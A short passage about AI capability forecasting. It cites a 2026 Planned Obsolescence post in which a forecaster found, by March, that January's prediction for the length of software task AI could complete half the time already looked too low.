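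Forecasts for the most capable systems still depend heavily on judgement. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviewed predictions made that January. By early March, the prediction for the length of software task that AI could complete half the time already looked clearly too low.
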